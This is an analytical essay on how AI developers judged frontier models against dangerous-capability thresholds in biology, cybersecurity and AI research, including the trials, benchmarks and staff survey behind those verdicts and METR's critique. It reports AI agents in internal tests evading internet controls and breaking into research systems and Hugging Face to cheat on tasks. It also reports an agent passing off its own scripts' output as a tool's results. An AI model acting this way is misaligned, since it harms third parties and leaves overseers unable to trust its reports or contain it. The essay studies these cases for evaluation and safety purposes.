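In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not applied to any earlier model. The ASL-3 threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic had to apply the safeguards unless it could show that the model was below that threshold.

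The most direct evidence came from a trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Average scores were 25% for the internet group, 63% for the group with Opus 4, and 42% for the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time. Anthropic put the uplift at 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

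Before the trial, Anthropic's threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

This is reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic reports a spread of ±13 points around the averages, or ±11 for Sonnet 4. If these are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Only the Opus 4 interval includes 2.8, so on these assumptions the trial supports treating the two models differently.

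The upper mark was less useful because no model could have reached it. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times, below the mark of 5. Anthropic also had an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, it was also out of reach, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The trial could therefore help rule out high risk, but it could hardly have established it.

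Anthropic's other tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules the capability out, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge of biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | A workable design that gets past several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

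Opus 4 scored above the upper threshold on one virology task, but it did no better than Sonnet 4 on the knowledge questions, and both did slightly worse than their predecessors. Anthropic considered the knowledge test unreliable because people graded it by hand. Anthropic also had Deloitte's biosecurity staff question the models over three days. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers reported that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

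Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own description calls for further evaluation, and the trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the final one. The company cleared it anyway, noting that it was below the upper mark and that Deloitte's experts found it similar to the previous model. Yet Anthropic did not clear Opus 4, even though its uplift was in the acceptable range. Clearing Sonnet 4 is defensible given all the results, since it scored lower on nearly everything, but it means that "cannot rule out" was a judgment about the results as a whole rather than the application of a rule.

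Anthropic also had reasons for the safeguards that predated the test results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections whether or not it turned out to need them. It wanted to have them ready before they became mandatory, and it expected to improve them through use. Both reasons add a benefit, *B*, that does not depend on whether the model is dangerous. The rule becomes *p* × *L* × *r* + *B* > *C*, and if *B* alone is larger than *C*, the safeguards are worth having even when *p* is zero. The decision is therefore even weaker evidence about *p*.

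Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required ASL-3. It said it would keep evaluating the model and might remove the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. In the longer report, it added that determining a model's status takes longer as models approach a threshold. Anthropic did rule out the next level, ASL-4, which covered substantial help to state weapons programmes.

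The difference between reaching a level and being treated as having reached it also affected Anthropic's other promises. In 2023 the company committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a journalist's post from the day of the release, argued that it may have abandoned this commitment. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken its word, since it had only treated the model as ASL-3, and another objected that the company had weakened its security requirements about a week earlier. Anthropic told the journalist that the 2023 policy was out of date and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. If a commitment takes effect when a model "reaches" a tier, a developer that only treats models as being in that tier may never have to honour it.

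### OpenAI's biological verdicts in 2025

Before it had a model to classify as High, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on June 18, that it expected upcoming models to reach that level. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected this of "some of the successors" of the company's reasoning model o3. OpenAI placed o3 itself below the threshold, but had already given it early versions of the safeguards to find their faults. The company conceded that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions about the bioweaponization pathways". It argued for acting anyway because nobody should wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough.

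ChatGPT agent followed on July 17. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it called the High rating precautionary. It reasoned that earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, that the new one was slightly better, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model over the threshold.

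This argument guards against approving ten small improvements in a row without noticing that they add up to a large one, which can happen when a developer compares each model only with the one before. But it doesn't show which model crosses the threshold for a High rating. It would have supported that rating for the previous model almost as well, and it would support it for every later model.

ChatGPT agent performed only slightly better than earlier models in tests. With browsing, a helpful-only version scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, a test on which even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score. SecureBio found the agent about as good as o3 on tasks that did not depend on finding and combining sources. But on ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. When the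 agent failed to install a protein-design tool that SecureBio asked it to use, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's results.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses the same precautionary wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5, which was released on August 7. OpenAI treated this model as High even though it had said in June that o3 was below High, and GPT-5 showed hardly any improvement over o3 on biology tests. On SecureBio's virology test, GPT-5 scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0%. GPT-5 scored lower than o3 on questions about dangerous human pathogens (53.7% to 58.3%) and higher on the hardest general biology questions (47.6% to 44.1%). SecureBio's specialists also found the helpful-only versions of the two models broadly similar.

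If the two models were about equally capable, *p* was about the same for both, so something else in the decision must have changed, most likely *C*. By August, OpenAI had built the full set of safeguards for ChatGPT agent. Extending them to another model cost much less than creating them, which lowered *C* and therefore the break-even point. OpenAI may also have decided that o3 was closer to the threshold than its June statement suggested. Under either explanation, the change of tier between o3 and GPT-5 does not show that GPT-5 was more dangerous.

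The press sometimes reported a precaution as a finding. The day after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Fortune (2025) wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance to 'novice' actors". That is how the tier is defined, but OpenAI had just said it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the definition.

### From biology to cybersecurity

OpenAI followed the same sequence in cybersecurity, making a forecast first and a precautionary determination some weeks later. It based the forecast on rapidly rising scores in capture-the-flag challenges, where a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming, scored 76% in November. OpenAI still placed the November model below High but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

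OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025) that it was now preparing and testing as though any new model might be High in cybersecurity. The decision covered models that did not exist yet, so no test of a particular model could have supported it. It makes sense because safeguards take time to build. If a developer starts building them only after tests fail to rule out High capability, it must either delay the release or release the model without them.

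Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that OpenAI had not given a date or said which types of model it meant. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for the warning was the models' growing ability to work for long periods without help. He also said that defenders would catch the brute-force attacks this makes possible "pretty easily" in any defended environment. Such detection lowers the expected loss, *L*, at least for well-protected targets. OpenAI's December post also described High differently from its framework. Under the framework, the test is whether a model removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, while the post referred to working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions.

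GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to get the rating, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. It paired each skill with a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes excelling on all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

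OpenAI's three cybersecurity tests are good for ruling out High capability but poor for confirming it. A model that fails any of them probably lacks something an attacker needs, but one that passes all three might still fail against a real target. The practice networks have no defenders watching for intruders and are less cluttered than networks in real use. The capture-the-flag challenges test separate skills along paths scripted in advance, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. When GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, OpenAI lost its usual grounds for placing a model below High, but it had no proof that the model had reached that level. The company wrote that it could not be certain the model had the abilities and could not rule them out.

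The margin over the previous model was narrow. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because its operations were not consistent enough. On CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI links to consistency, the newer model scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges, so the difference is about one challenge. The two models were level on professional capture-the-flag exercises.

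On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". The system card supports only the weaker claim that OpenAI was treating the model as High. A month later, OpenAI extended the cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

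### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind handles the same uncertainty by setting an alert threshold below the critical capability level and reporting separately on whether a model has reached each one. In 2025, for example, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold helps readers because the company can announce that it is worried without seeming to announce that a dangerous capability exists. "The model reached the alert threshold" describes a test result and is either true or false. People easily mistake "We are treating the model as High" for a similar statement about the model, when it reports a choice.

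An alert threshold protects the public only if it is far enough below the critical level to leave time to put safeguards in place. Scores on OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% to 76% in the three months to November 2025, so a developer with an alert threshold of 50% and a critical level of 70% could have passed both at once. Someone must also still decide whether a model above the alert threshold has reached the critical level, using the same imperfect tests. OpenAI's approach is cruder, but it keeps safeguards in place while that decision is being made.

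### A verdict without an end date

The main objection to precautionary determinations is that they can leave the factual question open indefinitely. OpenAI's biological determination was still precautionary when it released Astra in September 2026, fourteen months after ChatGPT agent. In between, it applied the High tier to many models, some much weaker than Astra. A label applied to every new model doesn't help anyone tell the models apart, and governments or biosecurity planners who need an estimate of *p* can't get one from it.

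Under the decision rule, even a developer acting in good faith can have little practical reason to find out whether its model meets the threshold. More research on *p* helps with the decision only if it could push *p* below the break-even point. In the invented example, the break-even point is 1%. Suppose the developer's best guess for *p* is 20%. To reverse the decision, a study would have to produce a result about 25 times as likely if the model falls short as if it meets the threshold, and few studies are that decisive. Once the safeguards exist, *C* shrinks to the cost of running them, so the break-even point falls further and the study would have to be even more decisive.

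Developers can reply that the best evidence, from trials with novices in a "wet lab" (a laboratory for handling living material and chemicals), takes a long time to collect and could still overturn the verdict. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it was investing in such studies. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4 system card that it had funded longer-term research on laboratory skills because it did not know how much those skills mattered compared with theoretical knowledge. Some experts it surveyed thought that people overstate tacit knowledge as a barrier. A few weeks after Opus 4's release, Ho and Berg (2025) raised the same question about the tests behind Anthropic's decision in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

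*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) reports the largest and longest trial of this kind, which randomly assigned novices to work with or without access to large language models (LLMs). The preregistered main outcome was completing a sequence of tasks that resembles reverse genetics, a method for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Access to the models did not improve completion, but so few people in either group finished that the researchers considered the result only weakly informative.

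In exploratory analyses, the researchers found signs that the models helped novices start tasks and get further through the protocols, though not necessarily finish them. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The researchers suggest that a demonstration may teach sterile technique, or how to recognize healthy cells by eye, better than text can.

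The results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on written questions and coding tasks. Average accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with models. On SecureBio's written virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, above the 22.1% average for expert virologists, while novices without models scored 5.1%. On a task that involved writing code to design DNA fragments, novices scored 77.8% with models and 16.7% without.

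Together, the two studies suggest that models help novices a great deal with biological knowledge and calculations, but that much of this help does not carry over to laboratory work. Nearly all the evidence in the system cards comes from written tasks, as did the results of Anthropic's trial with Opus 4. The researchers who ran the laboratory trial also say that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, but people read the scores as predictions of how useful a model will be to a novice.

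This is evidence that the models of mid-2025, the first generation to receive precautionary verdicts, did not reach the High threshold, but it is weaker evidence about Astra. The novices in the trial also had little training in using the models, and the paper recommends more training in future studies. OpenAI's threat model assumes an attacker who persists for weeks or months and would therefore have time to learn.

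Low completion rates make it especially hard for a trial to settle the matter. In another invented example, 5% of novices finish the work without a model, and a model that meets the threshold would raise this to 10%. A trial with 100 people in each group would detect no difference about 73% of the time if the model met the threshold, and 95% of the time if the model had no effect. After a null result, a developer that had put *p* at 20% should lower it to about 16%, still far above the 1% at which it would drop the safeguards. Reaching 1% with a single null result would require roughly 770 novices in each group.

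Laboratory studies could therefore overturn a precautionary high-risk rating, but trials of a realistic size are unlikely to do so while the tasks are so hard that almost everyone fails. Researchers could learn more from the same number of people by testing shorter tasks that a fair share of novices can finish, though they would then have to argue that the results apply to the whole process. They also have to work quickly. The trial published in February 2026 tested models from mid-2025, and OpenAI released Astra seven months after the trial's publication.

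## How did OpenAI move from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" for Astra?

Cybersecurity testers, unlike biology testers, can give a model the dangerous task itself by having it attack a real product in a laboratory and checking whether the attack works. This is probably the main reason OpenAI could reach a firm verdict on Astra's hacking ability within weeks, while the model's biological rating stayed precautionary. OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" on August 7, 2026, to "Critical" on September 1, and published most of the evidence when it released the model on September 3.

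### A conclusion reached overnight

OpenAI reached its preliminary conclusion on the night of August 6 and published it the next day. Its tests over the previous few days had indicated "significant advancements" in programming and cybersecurity, and it had also consulted experts. It gave no scores and named neither the tests nor the experts. It compared Astra only with earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had assessed as High.

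One night is a short time to weigh evidence about the highest tier. But "cannot rule out" is a weak claim, and waiting would have meant running Astra under the old security rules.

Readers could not verify the assessment, but OpenAI described how it was responding. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It began isolating test environments, restricting the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthening the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also added monitoring that covered the model's written reasoning, and promised to have government agencies and safety organizations test the model.

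### Two reasons for slowing down

The announcement came 17 days after OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind a break-in at Hugging Face, but Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that during internal cybersecurity tests in July, AI agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's, largely to cheat on test problems they could not solve. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had also hacked four other services. A research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not intend to release, carried out most of the activity. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol itself played a smaller part.

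OpenAI had not been monitoring those tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That mistake was a good reason to be more cautious about the next model, so the incident may have influenced the August announcement even though Astra was not involved.

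The table separates the measures by the reason OpenAI gave for them.

| Measure | Timing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the incident | Hugging Face |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, including some Astra training | After the incident | Hugging Face |
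| Hold on the largest training run, for future versions of Astra | Until August 28 | Both |
| Monitoring of training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | In force by August 18 | Hugging Face |
| Monitoring of all other use of Astra with tools | From August 7 | Astra |
| Pause on Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | From August 7, with many workloads still paused on August 18 | Astra |
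| Alignment tests that must come before internal use, then a limited internal release | Before the public release | Astra |

On August 18, OpenAI gave both events as reasons for slowing down. But on September 1, it linked the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident alone, so the pause should not be counted as a consequence of the Astra verdict.

The burdens clearly attributable to Astra are delays to parts of its development and release, which OpenAI has not quantified, and extra monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the monitored work. This figure does not apply to all of the company's computing, although Constantin called it "a fifth of the machine".

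### The automated tests

OpenAI led its announcement of the determination with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the software, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

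OpenAI suspected contamination and cites as an example a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that one. The scoring is also generous, because a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts succeeds completely.

OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. They date from June to August 2026, so the company probably finished the set after its preliminary announcement. Astra's success rate was 31.5%, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

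Scoring, rather than contamination, probably explains much of the fall from 100% to 31.5%. Since 31.5% of 20 is not a whole number, the figure is probably the share of individual attempts that worked. If every flaw were equally hard, that success rate would mean solving about 85% of them at least once in five attempts. Some flaws are surely harder than others, which would lower the estimate, but Astra's real ability is likely closer to its ExploitBench score than the two percentages suggest.

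Comparing Astra with GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI placed below Critical on September 22, helps identify the tests that distinguish the two models. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives Astra's ExploitGym score, and the other figures come from the system card.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 100% | 81.7% |
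| New set | Exploit 20 recent flaws in V8 | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in many kinds of software | 42.4% | 22.1% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in browser engines | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break 22 targets modelled on OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, also below Critical, beat GPT-6 Sol on two of these tests. According to OpenAI, it scored 79.1% on SEC-Bench Pro, about six points behind Astra, and 30.3% on ExploitGym. But like GPT-6 Sol, it broke only one target in Sandbox Bench, where all but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra's lead was therefore largest on the new set and Sandbox Bench, where it is very unlikely to have learned the answers in training. Its lead on these two tests is better evidence for the Critical determination than its perfect score.

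### The browser, the operating system and Irregular

In the trials closest to the definition of Critical, OpenAI's own experts supervised Astra's work on widely used software. Astra had a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (additional agents working under its direction). The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

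Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser and run commands on the computer underneath. The experts then discovered that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a machine configured to resist attack. OpenAI has withheld the products' names because some systems may still be unpatched.

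Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, evaluated Astra on FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One would let someone without an account read and change data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges.

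Irregular's result needs explaining because OpenAI's experts had seen Astra defeat a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while OpenAI gave it web access and a large team of subagents. If these resources explain the difference, Irregular's result is a lower bound that a well-equipped attacker could exceed. Irregular's targets may also have been harder to attack, with "fully hardened" meaning a higher standard than OpenAI's "hardened". Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the names and configurations of the products.

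OpenAI's September 1 announcement mentioned the contamination concern, but readers didn't learn of Irregular's results or the missing protections in the first browser trial until two days later. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that Astra had combined multiple flaws in the operating-system attack, but in the system card it wrote that Astra had found several and used one to complete the attack. An attack that needs only one flaw is not necessarily less serious, but the difference suggests that OpenAI wrote the announcement in a hurry.

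### Does the evidence meet the definition?

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can develop zero-day exploits against many hardened systems or carry out new attacks from a high-level goal. OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra met, but its plain-language explanation matches the first.

That explanation is looser than the definition. It replaces "hardened real-world critical systems" with "well-protected systems" and "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step", and it omits the requirement to cover "all severity levels". Some simplification is normal in an announcement, but each of these changes makes the claim easier to satisfy, so the evidence has to be compared with the original wording.

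Astra clearly developed "functional zero-day exploits". OpenAI's experts and Irregular both watched it do so in real software, and OpenAI began reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. The severity requirement is harder to interpret. Astra produced some of the most serious kinds of attack, including ones that take full control of a computer. Lesser flaws are presumably easier to exploit, but OpenAI doesn't report a systematic test across severity levels.

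"Without human intervention" describes the operating-system trial well but the browser trial less well, because people noticed that Astra's first success was on a weaker version of the browser and told it to try again on the official one. But they gave no technical help, and an attacker who wanted to break into the official release would have told Astra to target it from the start.

The word "critical" could mean systems that many people depend on, including browsers and operating systems, or more narrowly power grids, hospitals and banks. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios include disrupted industrial control systems and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system, but it reports no trial against either kind of target. Taking over ordinary computers in such places would still be a good first step toward an attack of that kind.

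The evidence supports the word "many" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" least well. OpenAI mentions "several" long trials on real targets but describes only two and gives no overall success rate. Including Irregular's browser, phone and database targets makes the range of products much wider, but Irregular did not count any of them as fully hardened. Two successes can't establish how often Astra would succeed elsewhere, so OpenAI had to extrapolate from them to "many".

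There was less evidence in September for the operations condition. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra solved nine of ten scenarios at least once and averaged a 59% success rate, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On shorter exercises, it succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion. These scores don't show that Astra's strategies were novel or that its targets were hardened.

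The Hugging Face incident is indirect evidence on the same point. A research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol spent days breaking into real companies through previously unknown flaws, without human direction. If Astra is better at hacking, it could plausibly do the same. But the incident involved many agents pooling their discoveries, and nobody has established that the systems they entered were hardened as OpenAI's definition requires. The incident also raises the possibility that OpenAI set the threshold for Critical too high, or interpreted it too strictly, when it rated models High.

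### How convincing is the verdict?

The best argument for the verdict is that the trials tested the dangerous ability directly. Major browsers and operating systems are also among the best-defended software, since their makers employ large security teams and pay outsiders to report flaws. A model that can defeat them can probably defeat many weaker systems, so two such successes are better evidence for the word "many" than two successes against average software would be.

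This reasoning may carry over poorly to other critical systems. Astra had the source code of both products, which someone attacking a factory's control system usually wouldn't have. OpenAI can partly answer this objection with SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts. Also, nobody in the laboratory was defending the target or watching for intruders, and Irregular's evasion results suggest that defenders would matter.

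The sceptic's better objection is that OpenAI had no visible standard for deciding. The company names rough, indicative thresholds for its biology tests but none in the text of its cybersecurity assessment. It also does not explain how many systems count as "many" or what result would have kept Astra at High. It writes only that, based on its evaluations, "we believe" that Astra meets the threshold. Other experts could have rated the model High on the same results, citing Irregular's failures against fully hardened targets.

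The September evidence showed that Astra could, without expert help, break some of the best-defended software in everyday use. That is enough to justify Critical safeguards and makes the verdict reasonable, although the claim that Astra could do the same to many critical systems was still partly a forecast.

### Who could use the capability

In its ordinary configuration, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which security teams use to confirm that a flaw is real. With Daybreak Blue, the access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. For authorized simulated attacks, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks, many of which fall outside the programme's purpose, Astra fully completed 3.5% of requests even with Daybreak Blue.

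Defenders without that access therefore lost much of the benefit of the new model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told reporters that, without the right safeguards, the same capabilities could make attackers more effective. Two months later, the company widened its offer with GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, November 5, 2026).

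### Later ratings and tests

On September 22, OpenAI placed two later models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, below the Critical threshold based on its automated tests, in which GPT-6 Sol showed no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did worse. The Critical rating therefore distinguishes between models, which OpenAI's precautionary High rating in biology had stopped doing.

Eight weeks later, the Critical rating also covered a second line of models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, separates the tests that informed the Critical assessment from "additional informational" ones. OpenAI had not made that distinction for the original Astra, so readers could not tell how much weight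 each result had carried.

The best later evidence on the original model comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. On its hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, the institute tests whether a model can mount novel attacks on a hardened corporate network. This is very close to the operations condition, for which OpenAI had little evidence in September. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported on December 1 that the original Astra had completed 11 tests before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one.

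The test used a simulated network, not the systems of a real bank or power grid. But the gap between 11 and zero is hard to attribute to chance, and it separates a model OpenAI rated Critical from one it rated High. The result also weakens the doubt raised by Irregular's findings, because the original Astra repeatedly succeeded against a network that the testers had designed to be hardened.

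## What do developers rely on when their tests are saturated?

OpenAI could distinguish Astra from its other models by giving them harder software to attack. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, but it had mostly run out of harder tests. It based its decision largely on what 16 of its employees said when asked.

### Opus 4.6 and the 0.6 line

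Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) states that Opus 4.6 solved an average of 21.24 of the 45 problems in the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On an internal suite that tests whether a model can improve machine-learning code and train small models, Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks. Another internal suite uses scaled-down versions of projects that Anthropic's researchers have worked on. Anthropic could rule out that a model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher if it scored below 0.6 on this suite, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

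The suite's designer chose 0.6 by judgment, so a gap of 0.013 means little in either direction. But a rule-out threshold lets a developer clear a model without further argument, and Opus 4.6 did not meet it, so Anthropic needed other grounds. It tracked how fast its models were improving and estimated that the pace had been steady for about a year, but it had low confidence in that estimate, which left the survey as the remaining grounds.

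Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act and keep track of its work). Anthropic reports that none believed it could. The staff estimated that the model raised their own productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. They said it could not manage a loosely defined task for a week, knew too little about the organization to set priorities, and was poor at revising a plan when new information came in. Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low".

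### METR's critique of the survey

METR reviewed this part of the report in the spring, with access to the survey questions. The most damaging objection in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is that the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covered too wide a range. An employee who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 49%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting employees write in any percentage.

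Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to believe that the company had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. It would not have contacted an employee who chose the lowest answer because they had too hard a threshold in mind, so the follow-up could only shift the results toward lower risk.

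One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the report still said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a negative one. After follow-up, 15 participants had answered "below 50%" and one had not answered directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report to say this.

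The wording of the survey also leaned towards clearing the model. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its introduction described staff's answers as a main input on ruling ASL-4, the next safety level, in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor issues. It was more worried about whether anyone can answer such questions well. Based on its own randomized trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity, METR doubted that the staff were calibrated, meaning that events they called 20% likely would happen about 20% of the time. It was especially sceptical of guesses about how much a model that the respondents had hardly used could improve with better elicitation.

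### What sixteen answers can establish

Even if all 16 people had understood the question perfectly and immediately ticked the lowest box (below 50%), their average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%. The result would have looked the same whether everyone thought 1% or 40%. Surveying more people with the same boxes would not have narrowed that range.

We also can't multiply the answers together, because the staff were all estimating one event, from much the same experience of the same model. Multiplying gives the chance that several independent events all happen, which for sixteen events with a 40% chance each is about one in 2.3 million.

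The sample size matters for estimating how many other employees would have agreed. If Anthropic had drawn the 16 employees at random and all had given the same answer, it could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 17% of its technical staff would have answered differently. In the first round, five of the 16 did answer differently, which is compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of the staff doing so.

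In the earlier invented example of a precautionary determination, safeguards were justified once the chance of a dangerous capability exceeded 1%. Answers of "below 50%" can't show that the chance is under 1%, however many people give them. The survey suggests that Opus 4.6 was probably not a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher, which is a much weaker claim than that the risk was "very low".

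In Anthropic's defence, the survey question was about an entry-level researcher, while the catastrophe in its threat model requires a model to automate nearly all the human work that advances a field. A model could have a 40% chance of being able to replace the junior researcher but only a tiny chance of being able to replace the whole research staff. The gap between the two is a real margin of safety, but the survey did not measure it, and METR argued that it may be smaller than it looks. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, AI progress could speed up enormously without full automation. METR also noted that Anthropic had assumed, without an explicit argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

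METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. Those months of use are strong evidence, but nobody can have that evidence before a release. Anthropic's verdict was probably right, but the published case for it was inadequate at the time.

The part of the survey that nobody counted may have been the most useful. For example, "It cannot manage a loosely defined task for a week" is a claim about a particular weakness, and a developer can check whether the next model still has it.

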